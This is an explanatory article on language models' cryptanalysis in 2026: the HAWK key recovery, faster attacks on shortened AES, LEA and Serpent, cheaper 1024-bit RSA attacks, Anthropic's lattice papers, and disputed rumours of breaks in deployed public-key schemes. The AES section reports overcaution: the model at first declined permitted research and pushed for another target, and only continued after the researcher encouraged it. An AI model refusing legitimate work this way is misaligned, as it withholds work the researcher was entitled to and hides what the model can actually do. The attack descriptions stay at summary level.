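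HAWK starts from a simple, highly regular lattice and disguises it. An attacker has to recognise that the public lattice and the simple one have the same shape. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already proved that a suitable extra symmetry in the lattice would make this much easier by letting the attacker work with a lattice of about half the dimension. They had not found a way to use this against HAWK, but the model found the symmetry that was needed.

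The Hacker News (2026) gives the estimated effort needed to recover a working key before and after the discovery. The smallest of the three versions was a challenge for cryptanalysts, and the designers intended the other two for real use.

| Version | Earlier estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | $2^{64}$ | $2^{38}$ |
| HAWK-512 | $2^{150}$ gates | $2^{108}$ gates |
| HAWK-1024 | $2^{288}$ gates | $2^{182}$ gates |

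For HAWK-256, the computation needed to recover a key fell by a factor of $2^{26}$, or about 67 million. Anthropic's program takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. At the same rate, $2^{64}$ steps would take roughly 28,000 years. The program then signs a message with the recovered key, and NIST's reference software accepts the signature, so there is little doubt about the result.

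The larger versions are still impractical to attack, and the computation required still grows exponentially with their size. Anthropic describes the effect as halving the effective key size, although the exponents in the table fall by only 28% to 41%. HAWK's designers confirmed that the attack roughly halves the block size needed in lattice reduction, and they withdrew the scheme because of it on 29 July, the day after the announcement. Doubling the parameters would have repaired HAWK but removed the efficiency that made it attractive. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* lists HAWK as withdrawn.

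#### How much the model contributed

Finding and checking the attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. Several copies of the model worked together, with access to published papers and mathematical software. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, and another then found a way to make it work. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management.

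In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), two researchers who had worked on HAWK or on attacks against it gave reasons not to overstate the model's contribution. Van Gent thought in retrospect that only one modest step had been missing. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that finding the right direction is harder than taking the last step. A person reached similar results later the same week.

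The model completed a line of research that people had started, and someone would probably have finished it soon without AI. The result still counts as useful cryptanalysis by a neural network, because much of cryptanalysis consists of such steps and expert reviewers had not taken this one in two years of public scrutiny.

### Shortened AES, LEA and Serpent

The same model also improved an attack on seven of AES-128's ten rounds. At first it declined to try and recommended another target, writing that it had found nothing because AES "is the most-studied block cipher in existence". A researcher replied that models tend to treat such problems as impossible and need encouragement. The model then rewrote its own instructions to look for new ideas, and found some for six rounds.

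For the attack on seven rounds, the researcher sent only three substantive messages over the next few days. They had no technical content and amounted to telling the model to keep looking for something worth publishing. The model found the main idea after three days. One stage of the best earlier attack had to try 256 values in turn, which the new method avoids. The method's extra calculation cancels part of the gain, but other savings help make the whole attack 200 to 800 times faster, depending on how one measures the running time.

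The model's first answer, a version of the judgement that neural networks are useless for cryptanalysis, was wrong about shortened AES. An experimenter who had accepted it would have recorded another failure. Failures from short or half-hearted trials are therefore weak evidence about what a language model can do.

The attack still requires about $2^{105}$ chosen plaintexts, all encrypted under the same key. A device that encrypted a trillion blocks a second would need about 1.3 trillion years to produce them. Nobody can run the attack, so the speed-up is an estimate. The accompanying code recovers the 24-bit key of a small AES-like cipher, but it measures only parts of the attack on real AES. The model took about a week to find and refine the method, and two researchers took nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct.

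Anthropic also reported preliminary results on two other shortened ciphers.

| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Rounds in the full cipher | Best earlier attack | With Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 7 | 10 | $2^{105}$ chosen plaintexts | same data, 200 to 800 times faster |
| LEA | 13 | 24 | $2^{98}$ plaintext pairs, $2^{86}$ work | fewer than $2^{30}$ plaintexts, under an hour on a desktop computer |
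| Serpent-128 | 6 | 32 | more than $2^{70}$ plaintext pairs, $2^{90}$ decryptions | practical |

The LEA result is by far the largest improvement. It reduces the data needed by a factor of about $2^{68}$ and turns a theoretical attack into one that can be run. Anthropic tested it by recovering randomly chosen keys, so it is easier to trust than the AES result, although some questions were still open in July. For example, some keys are harder to recover than others, and Anthropic had not yet determined exactly how much data the attack needs. The neural distinguisher mentioned earlier recognised only eleven rounds of LEA and did not recover a key.

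None of these attacks reaches the full cipher. For the stream cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1, the model sped up existing attacks by less than a factor of ten.

### Factoring and 1024-bit RSA

RSA's security depends on how hard it is to find the two prime factors of a large number. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found two ways to reduce the resources needed to attack old 1024-bit RSA keys. According to Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, one applies to forging signatures and the other to factoring keys. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

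Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports a 3.5-fold saving in computation and four billion queries for one forgery. Those queries would take about 46 days at a thousand per second. These are useful improvements on a key size that people should already have stopped using, but a 3.5-fold saving reduces security by less than two bits.

In September an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number. According to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, this was the second factoring record in 16 days, and RSA-2048 was still out of reach for conventional computers.

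### The lattice papers of November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic published results on the lattice problems behind the new post-quantum standards. It had used unreleased Claude models, as Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems on module lattices, whose extra algebraic structure makes schemes such as ML-KEM more efficient.

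A module lattice consists of $k$ components of size $n$. For a fixed $k$, the algorithm's running time grows as

$$n^{O(\log n)},$$

which mathematicians call quasi-polynomial. To see how slow this growth is, suppose that the time were exactly $n^{\log_2 n}$. It would be $2^{64}$ for $n=256$ and $2^{100}$ for $n=1{,}024$, whereas $2^n$ would go from $2^{256}$ to $2^{1024}$.

The real algorithm is far slower than this illustration at practical sizes. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of academic and other experts, had received the results two weeks earlier. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) says that the algorithm would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations to attack the smallest version of ML-KEM. Since $256^{125}=2^{1000}$, the exponent of $n$ would have to be well above 125. The best earlier attacks need vastly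 less computation and are still impractical.

The growth rate is also a poor guide to the security of larger versions of ML-KEM, which have more components of the same size, $n=256$. Doubling $n$ would add less security than people had thought, but no version of the standard does this. CIRG expects improvements to the algorithm soon, and leaves open whether they will make the real standards any easier to attack. Meanwhile, it recommends continuing the move to post-quantum schemes and choosing the highest security level each application can support.

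Anthropic found no better quantum attack on lattices without the extra structure, and some of its results strengthened the theory behind these lattices. It found no better conventional attack on any mainstream lattice scheme, with or without that structure. CIRG mentions in a footnote a separate line of conventional attacks on structured lattices, which run in slightly less than exponential time. These attacks use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logical puzzles take to solve.

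### Undisclosed weaknesses and the RSA-2048 rumours

The lattice papers appeared amid separate rumours about factoring. In late November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, citing several sources, said that OpenAI or Anthropic might have found a fast way to factor large numbers on ordinary computers. Such a method would break RSA at every practical key size. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026) reports that Aaronson had not seen the work, and that he wrote on 27 November that the breakthrough he had specific information about would not put any deployed system in imminent danger. No lab had published a way to break RSA-2048, and nobody had demonstrated one.

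One likely origin of the rumour was a group of six AI-generated papers from Google Research. In BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026), the security executive Charles Guillemet explains that the papers prove how long a known factoring method takes, without the unproven assumptions of earlier analyses. They don't make the method faster. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that by 30 November Germany's cybersecurity agency was examining claims that someone had broken RSA-2048, but the agency's interest is not evidence that the claims are true.

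On 2 December the Office of the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA officially confirmed a narrower claim. They announced in the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but they saw no immediate and widespread threat. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA also told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. On 3 December, after assessing Anthropic's results, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to replace older methods faster.

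Three days after the agencies' announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, not in software. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies now plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods.

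Neither the companies nor the agencies named the affected algorithms. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects what others have said. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be a conventional attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, which much of the web relies on. Schneier said he had heard from a reliable source that someone had broken one such curve, P-256, but added that cryptographers use the word "broken" differently from most people. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, advised assuming that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected.

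These are inferences and second-hand reports, and nobody has publicly confirmed a break of RSA-2048 or P-256. Official statements recommend adopting the post-quantum standards, which replace RSA and elliptic curves but not ciphers such as AES, so the weaknesses are presumably in the older public-key schemes. Outsiders cannot judge how serious they are, since a weakness could allow anything from a practical attack to a modest improvement in one that remains impractical.

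### The argument from missing mathematical structure

Language models have thus found weaknesses that the older arguments gave no reason to expect. People who still doubt that these models will break ciphers such as AES now base their case on the ciphers rather than on neural networks. They argue that a model analysing a design needs mathematical structure to reason about, and that a good symmetric cipher has none that would help.

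The cryptographer Jean-Philippe Aumasson gives the fullest version of this argument in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), which he wrote within days in response to the July results from Anthropic. He praises Anthropic's work but is confident that language models won't break any established scheme. The hash function BLAKE3, for example, is a long sequence of XORs, additions and rotations. XOR is simple in one kind of arithmetic and addition in another, and mixing them gives a calculation that is simple in neither. Designers also remove any pattern that would allow a shorter description of the whole calculation. Aumasson borrows the cryptographer Matthew Green's comparison of designing a symmetric cipher to dragging a tractor into quicksand and burying it under cement. Green thought that many more hours of intelligent work probably wouldn't untangle such a design.

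Public-key schemes can't avoid structure, because the owner of the private key needs a shortcut that nobody else can find. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, quoted a remark by Ian Cassels that cryptography mixes mathematics and muddle, and that without the muddle an attacker can use the mathematics. In these terms, RSA and elliptic curves have a lot of mathematics, while AES and the hash function SHA-256 are mostly muddle. Two days before Anthropic's lattice papers appeared, Cook wrote that lattices have plenty of structure too, and saw no reason why they should be immune to new discoveries.

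#### How well it fits the results

The lattice papers are the best evidence for the argument, because they compare similar problems with and without extra structure. The models found a new quantum attack on structured lattices and none on unstructured ones. The undisclosed weaknesses also support the argument if they are in older public-key schemes.

The results on shortened ciphers fit Aumasson's argument less well. LEA consists of additions, rotations and XORs, as does BLAKE3, Aumasson's example, yet the model reduced the data needed for the 13-round attack by a factor of about $2^{68}$. Researchers had evidently missed a great deal in 13-round LEA, although Aumasson also argues that nearly all attacks on symmetric ciphers are forms of differential cryptanalysis, which he says researchers have already explored thoroughly.

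The amount of earlier study seems to matter at least as much as structure:

| Target | Mathematical structure | Earlier study | Improvement with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1024-bit RSA | a lot | decades | 3.5 times less computation |
| HAWK-256 | a lot | two years of public review | 67 million times less computation |
| Seven-round AES-128 | little | more than almost any other cipher | 200 to 800 times faster |
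| 13-round LEA | little | less than AES | about $2^{68}$ times less data |

Both large improvements are on the less studied targets, one with a lot of structure and one with little, though four cases are too few to prove a pattern and the measures of improvement differ. Poseidon fits the same pattern. Aumasson names it as an exception among hash functions because it has algebraic structure, but the model's gains on it were as small as those on SHA-1.

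This supports another of Aumasson's reasons, that the established ciphers have survived thousands of hours of expert attack. Aumasson thinks the model's failure to find a stronger attack on AES is perhaps more significant than its improvement to the seven-round attack. That is fair if the failed attempts were serious, which has to be checked because the model was initially reluctant.

Another reason Aumasson gives is that the surrounding construction, meaning the rules for applying a cipher to messages of any length, is secure. He is referring to constructions with long records and, often, security proofs. Newer schemes can't be assumed to be secure in this way. SpoC's core held up, but two models broke the scheme through its rules for empty messages. Proofs can also be wrong, as KINDI's was. Earlier in 2026, Aumasson asked language models to look for errors in the proofs of papers from a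 leading cryptography conference, and they found problems in most of them, though a faulty proof doesn't mean that the result is false.

#### Shortened ciphers and future models

The results on AES, LEA and Serpent all leave some rounds unbroken, three in AES, eleven in LEA and 26 in Serpent. In each case the model made an attack more efficient on a number of rounds that people could already attack, at least in theory. Extending an attack by another round can be much harder. The complexity of the best known attacks on AES rises by a factor of about $2^{60}$ from six rounds to seven, so even an 800-fold improvement (just under $2^{10}$) is small by comparison.

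Anthropic anticipated this sort of objection in July, when it warned against assuming that language models will stop improving. It pointed out that a year earlier they could not break even the most basic ciphers. It also expected them to find dormant weaknesses in ciphers that have received too little study. Events in the following months support the warning about progress. In November, Cook argued that AI labs were probably not hiding a break of public-key cryptography, because an attack takes a new idea and therefore more creativity than proving a theorem that people already believe. A week later, two labs confirmed that they had found weaknesses in deployed cryptography.

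But better models don't guarantee better attacks on a given cipher. Full AES may have no weakness that an attacker could use, and we can't tell from progress elsewhere whether it has one. Aumasson's argument gives good reason to expect that AES will stay secure, but doesn't prove it. An attack on eight rounds of AES-128 that was clearly faster than trying every key would be much stronger evidence against that expectation than another improvement to the attacks on seven rounds.
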